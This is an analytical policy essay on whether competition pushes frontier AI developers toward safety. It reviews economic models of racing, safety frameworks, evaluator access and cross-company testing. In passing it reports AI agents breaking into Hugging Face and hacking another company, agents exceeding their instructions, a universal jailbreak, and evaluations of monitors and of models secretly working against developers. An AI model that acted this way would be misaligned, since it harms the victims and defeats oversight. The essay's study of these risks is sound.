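Research on AI competition has also moved from single decisions to repeated ones. In a formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), each developer decides once and may sacrifice safety to finish first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed competition between AI developers without a formal model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

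In their model, two firms develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. The threshold is how capable AI can become before it outpaces safety research and the institutions that manage it. Firms can improve their AI faster than the threshold rises. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which stays the same or rises as the leader moves further past the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

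Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. Racing means always developing at full speed. Pacing means, roughly, that a firm in the lead waits for its rival and for safety to catch up, after which both advance at the speed of safety. Which of these can last depends on three rates and on how dangerous racing is:

- *g* is the speed of safety progress, as a share of the firms' top speed;
- *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit;
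- *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

| Danger of racing | What can last | Example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two firms get if both race instead of both pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, they prefer to race, even though they might lose everything. They count only their own lost profits, so they may race when the rest of the world would want them to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for firms that cared about other people's losses.

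Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one example, a leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down and its rival never does, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. A difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing. In this range, believable evidence that a rival has slowed down could change what a firm does.

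Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. When firms can see each other's internal AI models only after a delay, they can sustain pacing in the middle range only if the delay is short. This supports letting outside evaluators see AI models before release, as long as rivals can learn what the evaluators find. However, this version of the theoretical model assumes that an internal AI model poses no danger until the firm deploys it. That assumption is too generous, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

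In this model, pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster or the danger of disaster is greater. This means that if red-teaming leads to safeguards that make racing less dangerous, it also makes racing more attractive, and developers may offset some of the added safety by going faster.

### How much of the race comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster developers race than they would under a common rule. In its model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three, but a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

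Slowing down gives safety research more time, which usually reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan measures the value of a month's delay by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risks added together. A racing lab accepts the delay only if that reduction is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25% a month, because the labs count all of the danger and one of them wins the prize however fast they move.

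The gap has two causes. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

The next table shows how this affects the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Scenario | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
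|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research. Gan then chose *κ* to fit, which meant attributing to the contest whatever the other forces couldn't explain.

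The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Gan puts it at about 91% when removing the contest first and 39% when removing it second. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The finding that the contest adds risk is more believable than the estimate of its share, since a valuable prize for arriving early gives every lab a reason to hurry.

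The labs in this model use up part of any safety gain by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the labs would race faster in response, so it would fall only to 66%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, cuts the risk to 53.6%, even though the labs raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. Because safety work lowers the risk without slowing the race, and the White House accord sets no limit on speed, Gan expects the accord's audits to leave the race as fast as before.

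If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by moving faster, and in Gan's model the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing red-teaming results, by contrast, reveals how safe a model is without giving rivals the research that made it capable.

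### Why firms that use AI may spend more on safety

Competition can have the opposite effect when firms lose customers after accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may damage its reputation or pay a fine.

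The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much training to add with its own data, and competes for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

*c* + *h* / *n*^*s*

where *c* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *h* is the extra cost of accidents at the basic level of training, *n* is the amount of useful safety data, and *s* is how quickly more data helps. Each addition to the data prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so an agency stops when the next batch would cost more than it saves.

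An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. This benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Suppose the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and *s* is 1. With two agencies, Tsoy's formulas give a safety level about 15% above the one that maximises industry profit. With five agencies, it is about 53% above.

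But more competitors don't necessarily mean more safety. If the agencies still do some of their own training, each of the five competitors aims for about 17% less safety than each of the two did, because it sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents. Competitors can therefore spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit and still spend too little.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but accidents cost it nothing directly, so it profits from safety only by charging higher fees. The agencies keep part of the benefit when they negotiate those fees. Suppose the provider gets half the benefit and the agencies still do some training themselves. If the provider's data is only partly relevant to the agencies' work (an exponent of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula), it invests about a quarter of what would maximise industry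 profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

Frontier developers are the providers in Tsoy's model, which gives little support to the idea that a market makes them race to the top. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and finds that competition between them lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. That sketch pairs agencies with providers before anyone invests in safety, so a provider can't win customers by proving that its AI model is safer. A race to the top would depend on providers being able to do this, and published test results could make it possible.

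Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that follow scaling laws, becoming rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. The exclusion makes sense because a company can count its chatbot's rude replies and bad advice and estimate how much more training would help, but it has no such record of catastrophes. A catastrophe could also do far more damage than the company could pay for, so its own expected loss would be a poor guide to how much it should spend on prevention.

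### What a race to the top needs

Gan's labs take business from each other by arriving early, while Tsoy's agencies do it by having fewer accidents. In both models, competition makes firms do more of whatever wins business. It raises safety only if safety wins more business than the speed a developer gives up for it. That is most likely under four conditions:

- **Safety is visible.** In the two-developer game, this means a high *p* and a low *q*. Buyers can't reward a difference that tests miss or get backwards.
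- **Buyers care.** They have to be willing to switch or pay more, which makes *b* large. It isn't clear how large *b* is for AI models.
- **Safety costs little speed.** Going fast gains a developer 1 in the game. If it gained only 0.2, *pb* would need to be above only 0.2. If being first won a prize worth 10, almost no safety score could compete.
- **Harm falls on customers.** A buyer will pay to avoid being hurt, but has less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A fine or lawsuit can make the developer bear a stranger's loss, but that incentive comes from the law and not from buyers.

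These conditions hold for some AI risks much better than for others. The table gives rough judgments, not measurements.

| | Hijacked email agent | Help with a biological weapon | Loss of control during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the risk? | Yes, through contests | Partly, since the details are dangerous to publish | Rarely, without access inside the company |
| Do buyers care? | Probably, since their own data is at risk | Less, and wrongful refusals annoy them | Little |
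| What does safety cost? | Extra checks and some blocked requests | Long tests and some blocked requests | Possibly a pause in training |
| Who gets hurt? | Mostly the customer | Mostly strangers | Possibly everyone |

A race to the top is most plausible for prompt injection and least plausible for loss of control, where an accident could do the most damage. Businesses can compare models' prompt injection scores and protect themselves by choosing a safer model. Success there is weak evidence that competition will also work for loss of control.

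### Does transparency create a race to the top?

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They argue that companies have a stronger incentive to follow good safety practices when they must disclose their practices and outsiders verify them, because companies that fall short would attract scrutiny. They conclude that transparency with third-party verification "effectively creates" a race to the top, and they also expect careful companies to face fewer lawsuits. They explain how this would work but offer no evidence that it has happened.

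In the two-developer game, verification raises *p* but does not by itself raise *b*. Suppose tests always detect the difference, so *p* is 1, but customers move only 0.5 in revenue. Both developers still go fast, even though the public can see it. Someone has to act on the results, but it doesn't have to be customers. Courts, insurers or governments can also make carelessness expensive.

The history of seat belts suggests that competition may not raise safety even when buyers can see the safety feature. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. Buyers could see it, and it protected them without slowing the car. Yet the US government didn't require seat belts in all new cars until 1968, after nearly a decade of debate and opposition from the car industry. Carmakers would have had less reason to resist the rule if buyers had already been pushing them to fit belts. Many buyers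 may not have cared enough, since 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws in 1984.

Competition may do little to raise safety when a product harms people whether or not they buy it. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence. That is plausible, but such evidence wouldn't have given drivers much reason to switch brands, because a driver who bought cleaner fuel would have faced the same climate as everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues see a similar problem in AI, since people can't opt out of its effects on society once it is in wide use.

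Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is insufficient and that competitive pressure may discourage companies from joining safety frameworks, so they recommend policy incentives. They are right that verified information makes it easier to reward careful companies, but the stronger claim that it creates a race to the top holds only where someone has a strong enough reason to act on the information.

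### Safety that nobody measures

Even a real race to the top may improve only the kinds of safety that tests measure. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers to divide between two problems. Public contests measure how often attackers hijack its agents, but nobody outside the company measures how often the agents exceed their instructions during long tasks. Suppose also that the expected harm from each problem is 60 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of engineers working on it.

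| Engineers on hijacking | Engineers on the unmeasured problem | Harm from hijacking | Harm from the unmeasured problem | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 30 | 36 |

Moving four engineers to hijacking, the problem the contest measures, cuts the harm from hijacking by 40%, so the developer does better in the contest. But total harm rises by 80%. Customers who choose a model by its contest score would be rewarding the developer for a change that increased total harm.

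This happens because the developer has a fixed number of engineers. In an extension, Tsoy considers several kinds of safety and lets firms buy as much training as they want. A firm then spends on each kind according to what accidents of that kind cost it, and spending more on one takes nothing away from another. A problem that costs the firm nothing still gets no money, but a contest on hijacking doesn't make that problem worse. Real developers are probably closer to the ten-engineer example just before a launch, when they have no time to hire and have to move staff from other work, as Anthropic did before launching Fable 5.

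Work on a measured problem can also help with an unmeasured one. A model that learns to ignore instructions hidden in emails may get better at ignoring them elsewhere. But developers can't count on this, since Cisco's tests showed that a model can do well on single messages but still be weak in longer conversations.

Developers find it harder to focus their safety work on a test when they don't know what testers will try. Using new scenarios in each round of a contest makes the testing less predictable, as do open-ended events such as the 2024 DEF CON challenge. Neither approach can reveal how much safety work a developer skipped on models it hasn't released.

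## Have AI developers raced to the top?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build frontier models more safely, and the race to the top is a large part of their case for building such models at all. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the idea was to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". He cited interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic had researched it for years although it earned no money. He said people who joined to work on it told the companies they had turned down that this was the reason, and those companies soon had interpretability teams too.

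In Amodei's account, safety attracts recruits rather than customers. Competition for recruits makes a race to the top more plausible than competition for sales alone would, because good AI researchers are scarce and many care about safety.

According to the race-to-the-top thesis, rivals will adopt a safety practice once Anthropic shows that a company can follow it and stay competitive. Copying a document takes little effort, so it is weak evidence for the thesis. The evidence would be stronger if rivals adopted versions as strict as Anthropic's and kept following them even when that interfered with a release.

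### The spread of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back training or release until a model's safeguards match the risk. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that other leading companies then released their own.

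| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 |

OpenAI's quick response fits the thesis best, but OpenAI was under pressure from the British government as well as from Anthropic's example. Before the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, the government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI announced in October that it was writing one.

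Governments probably influenced the later frameworks more than competition did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and the deadline explains that timing better than a wish to keep up with Anthropic. But governments could ask for frameworks partly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published examples.

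The copies varied in strictness. xAI's draft applied only to models that it had not yet begun to develop. The company promised a final version within three months and took about six.

Developers also took up some expensive safeguards at about the same time. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse of Claude Opus 4. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, this was a precaution, because the company hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July.

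OpenAI had warned in February that its models were close to giving novices real help with known biological threats, so it was probably preparing its safeguards before Anthropic acted, even though it looks like a follower. When two companies' models become dangerous at about the same time, one company will seem to copy the other even if neither is responding to the other.

### How the frameworks weakened

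Developers have also loosened their frameworks in similar ways. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI included a comparable clause in version 2 of its framework, from April 2025.

OpenAI's clause allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

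A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a developer prevents less harm by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. But if every developer has a clause like this, one careless company can give all the others permission to relax their standards. OpenAI's conditions limit how far its standards could fall, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions.

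Anthropic has also revised promises shortly before they would have become hard to keep. In its 2023 policy, it sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without writing the detailed warning tests for ASL-4 it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the old policy in October 2024, and that the current one did define broad capability thresholds for ASL-4. The removal of the promise wasn't in the main list of changes on Anthropic's website, but it was in a document linked from the same page.

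The most important reversal came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under version 3 of its policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This is another example of the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's reasoning makes sense, but it counts against the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic had made its own restraint depend on what its rivals were doing. If the race had led rivals to commit to pauses too, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop its pledge.

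The new version of the policy relies on regular risk reports, which Anthropic has let outsiders criticise. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report in May and said it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how people used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. A company that allows a review like this is more open than one that publishes only its own account. Still, a risk report only tells people about a danger that a pause would have reduced.

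By November, Anthropic may have crossed one of the remaining thresholds in its policy, "dramatic acceleration". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its position under the policy. If the company agrees with Cotra, its response will be a better test of its framework than when it published the first version.

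### Late reports and a restricted model

Developers have also been inconsistent about publishing safety reports on new models. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a model card in April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

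xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, and a model card appeared about six weeks later. The criticism may have helped, and if so it is a small example of a race to the top, in which people at rival companies defend a shared standard. But a report that comes after the release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day.

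The standard seemed weaker in China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that covered red-teaming. A year later, DeepSeek released V3.2 with a system card that mentioned no safety testing before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have tested the model without reporting it. Transformer argued that the lack of reported testing strengthened the case for American companies to race and cut corners, since dangerous models might come out anyway.

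Restricting access to a model costs a developer sales, so it is more expensive than writing a report. In spring 2026, Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the general public because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, although Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it nearly as capable as Mythos of carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI trained the model to refuse worrying requests from ordinary users and gave vetted users more freedom.

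UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that other outside red-teamers had confirmed this, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version. So OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example of keeping such a model from the public. In June, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by releasing Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Anthropic may have planned this all along, so the release isn't proof that competition forced the change.

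### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The two companies have also cooperated directly. In summer 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and in August both published the results. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

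OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's rules ahead of a user's requests and at keeping hidden instructions secret. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reported that the Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. Claude often declined to answer factual questions. OpenAI's models answered more of them but made up more false information, especially when they couldn't browse the web.

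Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons.

Both companies published results that made a competitor look good, which is a reason to believe the results. They also published at about the same time, which removes one of the main drawbacks of being the first company to be open, having to face bad headlines alone.

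The results are a poor basis for ranking the models, and OpenAI said it was looking for general tendencies. Each company knew its own models better than its rival's, and the models' settings affected the results. For example, Claude sometimes resisted jailbreaks better with its reasoning switched off.

Neither company gave up much, because the models were already on sale and any customer could have run similar tests. The exchange shows that competitors can cooperate on safety when they have little to lose. A regular exchange of unreleased models would show much more, because a company might have to delay a product after a rival found a flaw in it.

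### Have safety grades risen?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers from A to F. A panel of independent experts reads what each company has published and scores the company in six areas, including its safety framework, how it shares information and its plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire, which includes a question about which outside organisations tested a model before release and for what kinds of risk.

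| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

These first three editions of the index predate the embedded evaluators. Most grades rose over the year. OpenAI and Google improved more than Anthropic, as they would if followers were catching up with a leader. But the institute changed its questions and some of its reviewers between editions, so a small rise may not reflect real improvement. The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more about safety work it was already doing.

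The other five developers were still at D or D− at the end of 2025, so a customer who wanted a less restricted model had several to choose from. Companies had improved least in their plans to prevent a catastrophe, where mistakes could do the most harm. No developer scored above a D for these plans in either 2025 edition.

### The pledge to let evaluators in

The pledges to embed evaluators are the best recent test of Anthropic's thesis, because the order of events is clear. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman made the same promise later that day. OpenAI had known since July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but Altman had not made the promise until then. Anthropic's example very likely influenced his decision.

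In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, when working out the details of outside reviews, had each sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks, and METR's staff started work under terms that don't let the company block their findings.

This was a big change from 2023. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude had been informal and confidential, and *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* asked people not to call it an audit. In November 2025, OpenAI still reviewed and approved what its outside assessors published.

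Two months after the pledge, OpenAI announced a narrower programme with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and two of them were open about the programme's limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's pilot was to start in early December and last six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described six people working inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access".

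METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the study would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

Anthropic's programme also had limits. METR was the only evaluator with access close to an employee's, and SecureBio needed Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI copied the programme, but its version was still weaker. Anthropic had delivered more of its promise in five weeks than OpenAI had in nine.

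OpenAI then tried to set an example of its own. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, while a newer model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expected further large advances at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

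Publishing these figures helped OpenAI's competitors see how far it had got, as Pachocki acknowledged. The figures could also help developers slow down together, since each could better judge whether the others were holding back. But companies train and test their models on different data, so one developer's 0.70 may not mean the same as another's. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that another developer had agreed to the plan. If Anthropic or Google published comparable figures, that would be good evidence that developers copy openness from each other, not only from Anthropic.

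Google had been working on a different approach before Amodei's pledge. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind was testing models in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, this lets an evaluator keep its test questions secret from the developer while the developer keeps its model secret from the evaluator. That would make it harder to train a model to pass the test, but outsiders still wouldn't learn how the company makes decisions.

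Google doesn't appear to have announced embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that METR also works with Google and Meta, and that Elon Musk backed Amodei's proposal. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord. But a company can back an idea or sign the accord without giving an evaluator a desk or access to any records.

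### Did they copy Anthropic or respond to the same pressures?

Companies may adopt the same practice for reasons unrelated to setting an example, the simplest being regulation. A California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so a framework published after that date is weak evidence of a race to the top. But no law required the evaluator pledges when Amodei and Altman made them.

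The cause of OpenAI's later actions is harder to identify, because by November the company also had commitments to meet under the White House accord. Perhaps Anthropic's example led OpenAI to make its promise so quickly, and political pressure led it to act on part of that promise.

The hacking incidents also gave both companies a reason to invite outsiders in. Without the incidents, Amodei might not have made the proposal, and Altman might have ignored it. But Meta's model had also hacked another company, and Meta did not match Altman's pledge that day. Such incidents can make companies more willing to follow an example, but they don't determine whether companies do so.

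Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may have influenced the timing. It was preparing for a sale in November that could have been the largest of its kind ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic therefore had good reason to reassure investors that its risks were under control. This might help explain why it gave METR access before the sale, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made the same promise.

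Pressure from staff is less of a rival explanation, because Amodei thinks the race works through it. Employees who care about safety can threaten to leave for a company that takes it more seriously. But that pressure has limits. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety employees, they could no longer press the company from inside to keep its promise.

Overall, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's example gets rivals to make promises sooner but has less influence over how strict those promises are. It has not persuaded rivals to promise unconditionally to stop, or even helped Anthropic keep its own unconditional promise to do so.

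### The case against relying on a race to the top

A race to the top can make most developers safer and still leave the public exposed to the least careful one. Suppose there are eight frontier developers, and each has an 80% chance of adopting adequate safeguards before its models become very dangerous. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all eight do so is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If competition raises each developer's chance to 90%, the chance for all eight rises to 0.9⁸, or about 43%, which still leaves about a 57% chance that at least one falls short.

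The developers' decisions aren't independent. If Anthropic's example influences them all, they may succeed together more often than this calculation implies. The clauses that let developers respond to a careless rival could also make them fail together. Either way, the result depends heavily on companies that have shown little interest in following Anthropic.

A second objection is that Anthropic's speed also sets an example. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but mostly before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the finding doesn't show that he broke a promise. Still, rivals can see that Anthropic is moving fast, and they have a stronger commercial reason to copy its speed than its safety practices. Anthropic also recognises that its methods for building more capable models could spread. ETV Bharat reported that McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because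 the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

Anthropic can reply that it has never presented the race as a substitute for regulation. In his September essay, Amodei called for common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, which no company can impose on its rivals. In the meantime, lawmakers can build on voluntary practices. California's governor signed the law on safety frameworks in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first framework. By then several companies had their own, so it was difficult to argue that writing one was impossible or ruinously expensive.

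Anthropic can also argue that other companies would have built frontier models without it, and that fewer of them would have published safety frameworks or let evaluators test their models. Nobody can check this. Anthropic's entry may also have made the other companies hurry, in which case the safety practices it spread would have to make up for the time everyone lost.

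## On what terms do developers open proprietary models to outsiders?

Developers that give outsiders more access than customers get usually set terms for what evaluators may examine, which staff they may talk to and what they may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised much the same access in September 2026 but then agreed to quite different terms.

### What each level of access can show

Most outside testers have had only black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two further kinds of access to examine a system thoroughly. White-box access lets auditors see a model's weights and the calculations it performs, so they can find stronger attacks and retrain the model to see what it can do. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's records, such as its code, training data and the results of its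 own tests. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might let evaluators switch off a filter or read a model's chain of thought without seeing its weights.

Suppose the museum hires evaluators to find out whether its chatbot can give away the weekly quiz answer. The table shows what they could learn with each kind of access.

| Evaluators have access to | They can find out | They may still miss |
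|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Whether the messages they try get the answer | Messages they didn't think of |
| Filter settings and chain of thought | Whether the model or the filter protected the answer | Behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't reveal |
| Weights | Whether a little retraining brings the answer out | How the museum made its decisions |
| Training data and test records | How the answer got into the model, and whether the museum ignored earlier failures | Anything nobody wrote down |
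| Staff | What nobody wrote down, and which records to ask for | Anything staff don't know or won't say |

Evaluators with black-box access can prove that a flaw exists by getting the model to give the answer they are testing for. If they fail, they have shown only that their own attempts didn't work. That may be enough for a minor update to a familiar model, but not for judging whether a company would notice its agents misbehaving during training.

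An evaluator can have a lot of one kind of access and little of another. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights but none of the developer's records. METR's staff at Anthropic can see many internal records but not the models' architecture.

The amount of evidence also matters, and so does who picks it. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs. Evaluators who examine 100 runs chosen at random have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing a bad one. With 1,300 runs, about as many as outside researchers received after the Hugging Face attack, the chance is about 73%. Evaluators can't rely on these odds if the developer picks the runs, because it may have left out the bad ones, by accident or on purpose.

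### How access deepened

Evaluators first got early versions of models and later internal records. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In 2024 it offered the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees, so it could compare what Anthropic had written with what its staff knew.

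Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. So Google and Meta had also given an outside evaluator some access, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further. METR staff have also spent weeks at a time stress-testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

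### The agreements compared

By November 2026, Anthropic had announced three tiers of access and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. Reuters reported most of Anthropic's terms. Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length, and ITPro described what each of the four organisations would examine. The government institutes work under separate voluntary agreements.

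| Agreement | Scope | Access and staff contact | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Hacking, chemical and biological risks; security of agents | Early access to models; Anthropic promised staff to work alongside its evaluators | Developers describe some of the findings |
| UK AISI | Misuse safeguards, including those for biology | Joint testing with developers, with quick feedback on flaws | The institute and developers each publish some results |
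| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Limited information for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | Broader than the first tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, company laptops, office space; staff may talk as they would to colleagues | No veto; narrowly defined redactions that METR can publicly challenge |
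| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
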